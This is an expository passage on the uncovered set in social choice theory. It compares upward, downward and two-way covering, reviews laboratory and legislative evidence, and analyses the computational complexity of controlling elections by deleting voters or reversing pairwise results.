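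If v + w is at least 1, spending everything on project 1 is a Condorcet winner. Small changes in the voters' values usually don't alter this, because Plott's condition doesn't apply at the edge of the policy space. If v + w is less than 1, voters 2 and 3 both prefer some mixture of projects 2 and 3 to spending everything on project 1. The downward set then contains exactly the budgets that spend at least a share v on projects 1 and 2 together. With v = 0.6 and w = 0.3, it excludes budgets that spend more than 40% on project 3.

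### When the versions agree again

With infinitely many policies, the versions of covering can coincide even when some policies tie. Duggan proves that upward, downward and two-way covering coincide if majority preference is continuous and ties are thin. Majority preference is continuous if a small enough change to either policy never overturns a win. Ties are thin if, whenever y ties x, tiny changes to y can produce a policy that beats x and another that loses to x.

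Upward covering then implies downward covering. Suppose that x covers y upward and z ties x. Some policies arbitrarily close to z beat x, so they also beat y. If y beat z, then by continuity y would beat every policy close enough to z, which is a contradiction. So every policy that beats or ties x also beats or ties y, which is equivalent to downward covering. The reverse argument uses nearby policies that lose instead of ones that win.

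The dollar game meets only half of the condition. The division (50, 0, 50) ties (0, 0, 100). Moving a cent from player 1 to player 2 makes it beat (0, 0, 100), but no change can make it lose, because player 2 cannot get less than nothing. The half that holds makes upward and two-way covering agree, but because the other half fails, downward covering can exclude more divisions.

Miller explains that ties in spatial models are normally thin when the number of voters is odd and each voter's own indifference is thin, as it is when voters judge policies by distance. With an even number of voters, whole regions of policies can tie, and widespread indifference among the voters has a similar effect. *The uncovered set and indifference in spatial models* (2011) reports that the existing definitions give different results in these cases.

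### When the sets are non-empty

Suppose everyone wants to spend as much as possible, and any amount below $1 million is allowed but $1 million itself is not. Every amount is covered by a larger one, so all three uncovered sets are empty. This cannot happen with a finite list of candidates.

Duggan gives conditions that prevent it. They also cover a second useful property, that some member of the uncovered set covers each excluded policy. Without it, a committee might exclude a policy and have no eligible policy to offer as the reason. For policies represented as points in space, the conditions use three ideas:

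- **Continuity.** If x beats y, then x also beats every policy close enough to y.
- **Closed and bounded rivals.** The policies that beat or tie x do not run off to infinity, and they include their own boundary.
- **No sudden loss of rivals.** If y beats or ties x and x changes slightly, some policy near y beats or ties the changed x.

| Version | Enough for a non-empty set | Enough for a member to cover each excluded policy |
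|---|---|---|
| Upward | Continuity, and closed and bounded rivals for at least one policy | Closed and bounded rivals for every policy, and a policy that beats x near every policy that ties x |
| Downward | The same as upward, and no sudden loss of rivals | Closed and bounded rivals for every policy, and no sudden loss of rivals |
| Two-way | The same as upward | The same as downward |

The upward set is therefore non-empty under weak conditions but needs half of the thin-ties condition for the second property. Without it, a search starting from a covered policy x may lead to an uncovered policy z that ties x. Every policy that beats z also beats x, but z does not cover x because covering requires beating. Duggan's conditions are sufficient, but the property may also hold in some cases that don't meet them.

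### A single undominated policy

When ties are thin, an undominated policy x must be the Condorcet winner, because if another policy y tied x, some policy close to y would beat x. All three uncovered sets therefore contain only x.

Gary Cox claimed in 1987 that, under mild conditions on preferences, the upward set equals the core when the core is not empty. Bhattacharya, Brosi and Ciardiello (2018), in *The Uncovered Set and the Core*, point out that the proof needs an odd number of voters. They show that, with an even number, a sole undominated policy makes up the whole upward set only if it is also the Condorcet winner.

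The counterexample has four voters with ideal points at the corners of a square. The centre is the only undominated policy. The policy halfway between the centre and the midpoint of the bottom side ties with the centre, because the two bottom voters prefer it and the two top voters prefer the centre. The centre therefore does not cover that policy.

Nothing else covers it either. The points on the cross joining the midpoints of opposite sides through the centre all tie one another, and every point off the cross loses to some point on it. The cross is therefore a stable set, and all its points are uncovered. The full upward uncovered set is larger than the cross, with four petals that each reach from the centre to the midpoint of a side.

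A committee of four that used upward covering could keep many policies even though only one is undominated. Adding a fifth voter at the centre would make the centre the Condorcet winner and eliminate every other policy.

### Laboratory committees

*The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2015) summarises 103 laboratory sessions that tested whether committees choose uncovered policies. Each participant had an ideal point on a plane and earned more money the closer the final policy was to it. Voting began at a policy outside the Pareto set. A randomly chosen participant proposed a new policy, the group voted on it, and a second vote decided whether to continue. The last proposal to win a majority became the outcome.

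The five-person groups used computers and could exchange anonymous messages. The 35-person groups used paper and communicated little or not at all. A near miss is an outcome within one grid unit of the uncovered set.

| Design | Sessions | Inside the set | Inside or a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, first layout | 28 | 28 (100%) | 28 (100%) |
| Five people, second layout | 28 | 17 (61%) | 21 (75%) |
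| 35 people, first layout | 25 | 10 (40%) | 16 (64%) |
| 35 people, second layout | 22 | 10 (45%) | 13 (59%) |
| All | 103 | 65 (63%) | 78 (76%) |

Bianco and colleagues also describe a reanalysis of committee experiments that Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott published in 1978, before Miller applied the uncovered set to majority voting. In one series, 12 of 15 committees chose a policy inside the uncovered set. The set predicted those outcomes better than any of the 16 theories that Fiorina and Plott had compared.

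#### A large set is easy to hit

The perfect score in the first layout is weaker evidence for the uncovered set than it seems, because that set took up about 64% of the Pareto set. Outcomes scattered evenly over the Pareto set would have landed in the uncovered set about 18 times in 28.

The second layout gives a better test because the researchers moved one participant's ideal point, which shrank the uncovered set to 18% of the Pareto set. If outcomes were scattered evenly across the Pareto set, about five would fall in the uncovered set, but 17 did. The Pareto set contained 101 of the 103 outcomes, but it is much larger. Bianco and colleagues calculate that the uncovered set predicts outcomes more efficiently for its size.

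The researchers tested whether committees might settle near the middle regardless of which policies cover which others. They considered the "strong point", the policy that the smallest area of other policies can beat, and cut the plane into four slices around it. They reasoned that if the strong point alone explained the results, each slice would contain about a quarter of the outcomes. Instead, slices that held more of the uncovered set also held more of the outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant at the 1% level. This counts against an even spread around the strong point, though committees could be drawn to the middle unevenly.

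The evidence is strongest for small groups that can talk. In the large groups, most outcomes fell outside the set unless near misses count.

#### Which version did they compute?

The chapter defines covering as downward covering, but the computer procedure tests upward covering. It places a coarse grid over the plane and takes each policy x in turn. For every y that beats x, it checks whether all the policies that beat y also beat x. If they do for any y, it removes x. It then repeats the test on a finer grid.

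With five or 35 voters, ties on the plane are thin, so the choice of version should matter little. Duggan also shows that, under continuity, as the grid becomes finer, a computed set can approach only policies in the deep uncovered set, whichever version the program uses.

### Legislatures

Testing is harder in real legislatures because researchers must estimate both the members' ideal points and the bills' positions. Bianco and colleagues report three US Senate debates in which voting moved from the status quo into the uncovered set and ended there.

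One was the 1974 debate on federal aid to schools, which also concerned busing for racial integration. The Democratic leadership's original bill lay outside the estimated uncovered set. A series of amendments moved it inside, and the final version fell outside the set computed for Democratic senators alone. This is evidence against the view that the majority party controlled the result. It distinguishes less clearly between the uncovered set and a rival prediction based on the Senate's 60-vote rule for ending debate, because the two predicted regions largely overlap.

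The researchers studied a change in Israel's electoral system. From 1996, voters cast separate ballots for prime minister and parliament, which made it easier for small parties to win seats. Before the change, the uncovered set for the parties in parliament was a single point, the Labor Party's position. Afterwards it was much larger, although the set computed from voters' positions had barely moved. Parliament later restored the old system. The larger uncovered set coincided with a parliament that the researchers call dysfunctional, but the case doesn't test whether laws fell inside the set.

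The Senate has 100 members and the Israeli parliament has 120. Because both numbers are even, the policies that tie with a given policy can fill a whole region. The upward, downward and two-way uncovered sets could therefore differ more than in the laboratory, but the chapter does not compare them.

### Party competition

With finitely many candidates, the two-way set contains every candidate whom a party might nominate in equilibrium. McKelvey conjectured that the same holds for a continuum of platforms, and Banks, Duggan and Le Breton proved it in 2002 for the standard model, in which indifferent voters toss a coin. If y covers x both ways, y beats x and does at least as well as x against every opposing platform, so a party that might choose x would do better choosing y.

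This result doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists. A party's chances can jump when its platform changes slightly, because voters who were indifferent take a side. Barelli, Govindan and Wilson (2013), in *Competition for a Majority*, give examples with three voters and two policy dimensions that have no equilibrium. They also prove that an equilibrium exists, under a suitable tie-breaking rule, when two parties divide budgets among constituencies and each constituency supports whichever party offers it more. With equal budgets, the parties are competing over how to divide a dollar. McKelvey's limit then doesn't exclude any division that spends the whole dollar.

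Duggan and Jackson (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium and Deep Covering in Multidimensional Electoral Competition*, avoid the existence problem by treating voters as players too. In their model, indifferent voters can choose how to vote instead of always tossing a fair coin, and an equilibrium always exists.

The drawback is that equilibrium platforms can now lie outside the two-way set. Suppose that y covers x both ways and that both tie z. If indifferent voters break the tie between x and z in favour of x, but the tie between y and z in favour of z, then x does better than y against z. This reversal cannot happen if y deeply covers x, because any platform that beats or ties y must beat x outright. Duggan and Jackson prove that equilibrium platforms always lie in the deep set if voters treat the parties equally, meaning that swapping the parties' platforms also swaps their votes.

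Without equal treatment, even that limit can fail. In an example with seven platforms, one party chooses a deeply covered platform a third of the time and sometimes wins with it, because voters resolve certain ties in that party's favour. The party could do equally well with the platform that covers this one, so it has no reason to prefer the covered platform.

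## Changing the winner by removing voters

A clear winner under either condition may still depend on a few ballots. One measure of a result's security is the smallest number of voters whose removal makes another candidate win. For Hutchinson in the Oakland school board race, that number was 49 under the Condorcet condition and zero under the uncovered-set condition.

Theorists call this problem constructive control by deleting voters. A hypothetical chair knows every ballot and wants to make a particular candidate win by removing voters, perhaps by purging the electoral roll. The smallest number of voters the chair must remove is also the smallest number of accidentally lost ballots that could make that candidate win.

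### Thirteen voters and eight candidates

Berghammer and Schnoor work through an election with four groups of voters:

- 3 voters rank acegbdfh;
- 3 voters rank abcdefgh;
- 3 voters rank badcfehg;
- 4 voters rank hgfeabcd.

Candidate a beats c and d 13–0, b 10–3, and each of e, f, g and h 9–4, so a is the Condorcet winner. Using upward (Gillies) covering, their program found how many voters must go before each candidate wins:

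| Candidate | To become the Condorcet winner | To become uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 8 | 7 |
| c, d | impossible | 13 (nobody votes) |
| e, f, g | impossible | 5 |
| h | 6 | 5 |

The first column is easy to check by hand. Only three voters prefer b to a, so b can beat a only if at most two of the other ten voters stay. Those two can be any of the ten, so there are 45 ways to remove eight voters. Likewise, only the last group of four voters prefers h to a, so h can beat a only if at most three of the other nine stay.

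Only voters in that last group prefer e, f or g to a. Once the group outnumbers everyone else, e, f and g all beat a but lose to h, whom the group ranks first. Candidates c and d cannot beat a because every voter prefers a to both.

### Why it is easier to become uncovered

A Condorcet winner is always uncovered, so making a candidate uncovered never takes more removals than making it the Condorcet winner. It takes one fewer for b and h, because a cannot cover a candidate it only ties. For example, removing five voters can leave the four hgfeabcd voters and four who prefer a to h, so a and h tie 4–4. The reduction is larger for e, f and g, because they no longer have to beat h as well.

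Becoming uncovered is also worth less than becoming the Condorcet winner, because other candidates can be uncovered at the same time. One solution that makes e uncovered removes two acegbdfh voters and all three abcdefgh voters. Candidates a, f and h are then uncovered too, so e would still have to win a tiebreak.

### Removals create ties

Thirteen strict ballots cannot produce a tie between two candidates, so all the usual versions of covering agree at the start. Removing five voters leaves eight, so ties become possible and the versions can disagree.

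In the solution for e, candidate h beats g 7–1 and nobody beats h, so h covers g upward. But g beats b 5–3, while h only ties b 4–4, so h does not cover g downward. Candidate g is therefore outside the upward set but inside the downward and two-way sets.

The smallest numbers in the table happen to be the same under all three versions of covering, but the groups of voters that can be removed are not all the same. To make g uncovered by removing five voters, the chair can choose any of 111 groups under downward or two-way covering, but only 15 under upward covering, and each of those 15 includes all three badcfehg voters. Anyone studying the security of an election must therefore choose a version of covering before counting removals.

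### The formula for upward covering

Let C be the majority relation, written as the matrix of ones and zeros that we earlier called W. Berghammer and Schnoor define upward covering as

G = C ∩ ¬(Cᵀ ; ¬C).

Here Cᵀ is C with every arrow reversed, and ¬ swaps the ones and zeros. The semicolon joins two relations, linking x to y if some z connects them. Working outwards from the brackets:

1. Cᵀ ; ¬C links x to y if some z beats x but does not beat y.
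2. The outer ¬ keeps only the pairs for which there is no such z.
3. C ∩ keeps only those pairs in which x also beats y.

By this formula, x covers y if x beats y and every candidate that beats x also beats y. In the eight-voter election above, h covers g because h beats g and nobody beats h. Although f beats e, it does not cover e, because g beats f but only ties e.

To solve the removal problem, the program RelView evaluates this formula for all 2¹³ (8,192) possible sets of remaining voters. It then picks the largest sets that leave the chosen candidate uncovered.

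### Why the general problem is hard

In 1992 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether removing k voters can make a given candidate the Condorcet winner. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) gives another proof. Berghammer and Schnoor announced the same result for the upward uncovered set in 2013 and published it in a journal as *Control of Condorcet voting* (2015).

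The construction starts from a puzzle called exact cover by four-element sets. Suppose there are 16 items and 12 sets, with four items in each set and each item in three sets. The puzzle is to decide whether four of the sets together contain every item exactly once. Puzzles of this kind are NP-hard in general. The construction turns the puzzle into an election in which removing voters corresponds to choosing sets.

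The election has a candidate x, whom the chair wants to win, and two candidates for each item i, a blocker bᵢ and a helper sᵢ. Each set has one voter, who ranks the blockers of the 12 items outside the set first, then x, then all the helpers, and finally the blockers of the four items in the set. Five extra voters complete the election:

- two rank s₁ b₁ s₂ b₂ … s₁₆ b₁₆ x;
- two rank x s₁₆ b₁₆ … s₂ b₂ s₁ b₁;
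- one ranks x first, then all the helpers, then all the blockers.

The results are:

- every blocker beats x 11–6;
- x beats every helper 15–2;
- every blocker beats the helpers of other items 11–6;
- every blocker beats its own helper 9–8.

A chair who may remove at most four voters can overturn only the 9–8 results between blockers and their own helpers, because the other leads are too large. Candidate x becomes uncovered exactly when every helper beats its own blocker, since x then reaches each blocker through its helper.

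Suppose the chair removes the voters for four sets. If an item is in exactly one of them, its blocker loses three votes and its helper loses one, so the helper now wins 7–6. If the item is in two of them, each side loses two votes and the blocker still wins 7–6. The four sets have 16 places in total and there are 16 items, so if no item appears twice, every item appears once. The chair therefore succeeds exactly when the four sets solve the puzzle. Removing fewer than four of these voters never works, because a helper whose item is in a removed set can at best tie.

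The extra voters here differ from those in the 2013 proof, which has a gap. Some of its extra voters rank all but one of the blockers above their helpers. Removing four of those voters, each for a different item, makes x uncovered whether or not the puzzle has a solution. The five voters above all rank every helper above its own blocker, so removing them never helps x. This repair works for any number of items n that is a multiple of four and at least 16, using n/4 − 2 voters of each of the first two kinds and one of the third.

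### What NP-hardness protects against

Unless P = NP, no method can always quickly find the smallest group of voters to remove. Two further results strengthen this for the Condorcet condition.

A chair who wants to remove k of n voters could try every group of k voters, which takes about nᵏ steps. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) cites a proof that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of removals. This is strong evidence that the exponent must grow with k in any algorithm, so the search soon becomes impractical as k increases.

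Unless P = NP, the chair also has no fast way to find a group close to the smallest one that works, as Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*. Many other NP-hard problems do have fast methods that come close to the best answer. Here, even finding a group of any size that works is NP-hard. Removing everyone does not help, because an election without voters has no Condorcet winner.

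The problem can be difficult only when no voter ranks the chair's preferred candidate first, since otherwise the chair could make that candidate win by keeping one such voter and removing everyone else. The result does not carry over to the uncovered set, because the chair could remove every voter, which would leave every candidate uncovered.

None of this makes a particular election safe. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as elections grow, and a computer can easily check all 8,192 sets of voters in the 13-voter election. Because voters with identical ballots are interchangeable, the chair only has to decide how many to keep from each group, which leaves 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 320 combinations. In a 2014 conference summary of their work, Berghammer and Schnoor report that their program also handled elections of realistic size, and argue that NP-hardness alone is not enough to call a voting rule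 secure.

The number of voters who must be removed to change the winner is also separate from the difficulty of finding them. If one missing ballot could change the result, the election is fragile even when the general problem is hard to solve. That hardness can also make it harder for an honest auditor to prove that no small group of removals would change the result.

A chair who only wants to stop a Condorcet winner can easily do so by finding the winner's narrowest victory and removing enough of the voters who supported the winner in it to erase the margin. In the example, removing five voters who prefer a to h leaves the two tied.

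### Changing ballots instead of removing them

The standard measure of how decisive an election is, the margin of victory, is the smallest number of voters who would have to change their rankings to alter the outcome. Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026), in *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, use it to study how large the margin must be for officials to add random noise that protects voters' privacy and still announce the right winner. If a trusted office holds the ballots, the margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

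This margin is quick to compute for the Condorcet condition. Changing a ballot can reduce a candidate's lead by two votes, while removing one can reduce it by only one. Since *a*'s narrowest lead in the 13-voter election is five votes, changing three ballots is enough to stop *a* from being the Condorcet winner.

Changing ballots can make candidate c uncovered, although no removal can do so while anyone still votes. If the three acegbdfh voters switch to ceagbdfh, e beats a 7–6. Candidate c still beats e 9–4, so it can reach a through e and is now uncovered.

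### Reversing pairwise results

The margin of victory used earlier to compare uncovered candidates counts reversed arrows. Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2019), in *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory*, also apply it to losers, counting how many arrows must be reversed to bring a candidate into the uncovered set.

If there are no ties, the two-step rule puts a losing candidate x in the uncovered set when every candidate who beats x loses to someone x beats. With m candidates, this takes at most log₂ m reversals, rounded up, so ten are enough for 1,000 candidates. In any group of candidates who beat x, at least one beats half or more of the others. We can reverse x's loss to that candidate, set aside everyone that candidate beats, and repeat with the rest.

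Finding the exact minimum is harder for losers than for winners. For winners there is a fast method, even when reversals have different weights. For losers, the known method tries all small groups of reversals, and a truly fast one is unlikely to exist. If the weights differ, the problem for losers is NP-hard.

Counting arrow reversals can be misleading in an election. In the 13-voter example, reversing a loser's result against a is enough to make that loser uncovered, so all seven losers look equally close to being uncovered. All 13 voters prefer a to c, yet c looks like the greatest threat to a, because reversing c's losses to a and b would make c the Condorcet winner, while every other loser would need at least three reversals. The measure suits a sports league, where one match decides each result, better than it suits an election.

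The margin can still help break ties. Brill and colleagues simulated tournaments with 5 to 30 candidates and found that, on average, about 1.4 to 2 uncovered candidates shared the highest margin, depending on how the results were generated. This number did not grow with the number of candidates. The margin was much worse at separating losers, because in most tournaments every loser could enter the uncovered set with at most two reversals.

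Döring and Peters (2024), in *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions*, take the size of each win into account by counting how many individual votes on pairs of candidates would have to change to make a winner lose or a loser win. For the weighted uncovered set, a computer can find this number quickly for winners, but the problem is NP-complete for losers. They suggest that a number close to zero may justify a recount. The number differs from a count of voters because one voter can change several pairs at once, and the method allows changes that no single ranking could produce.
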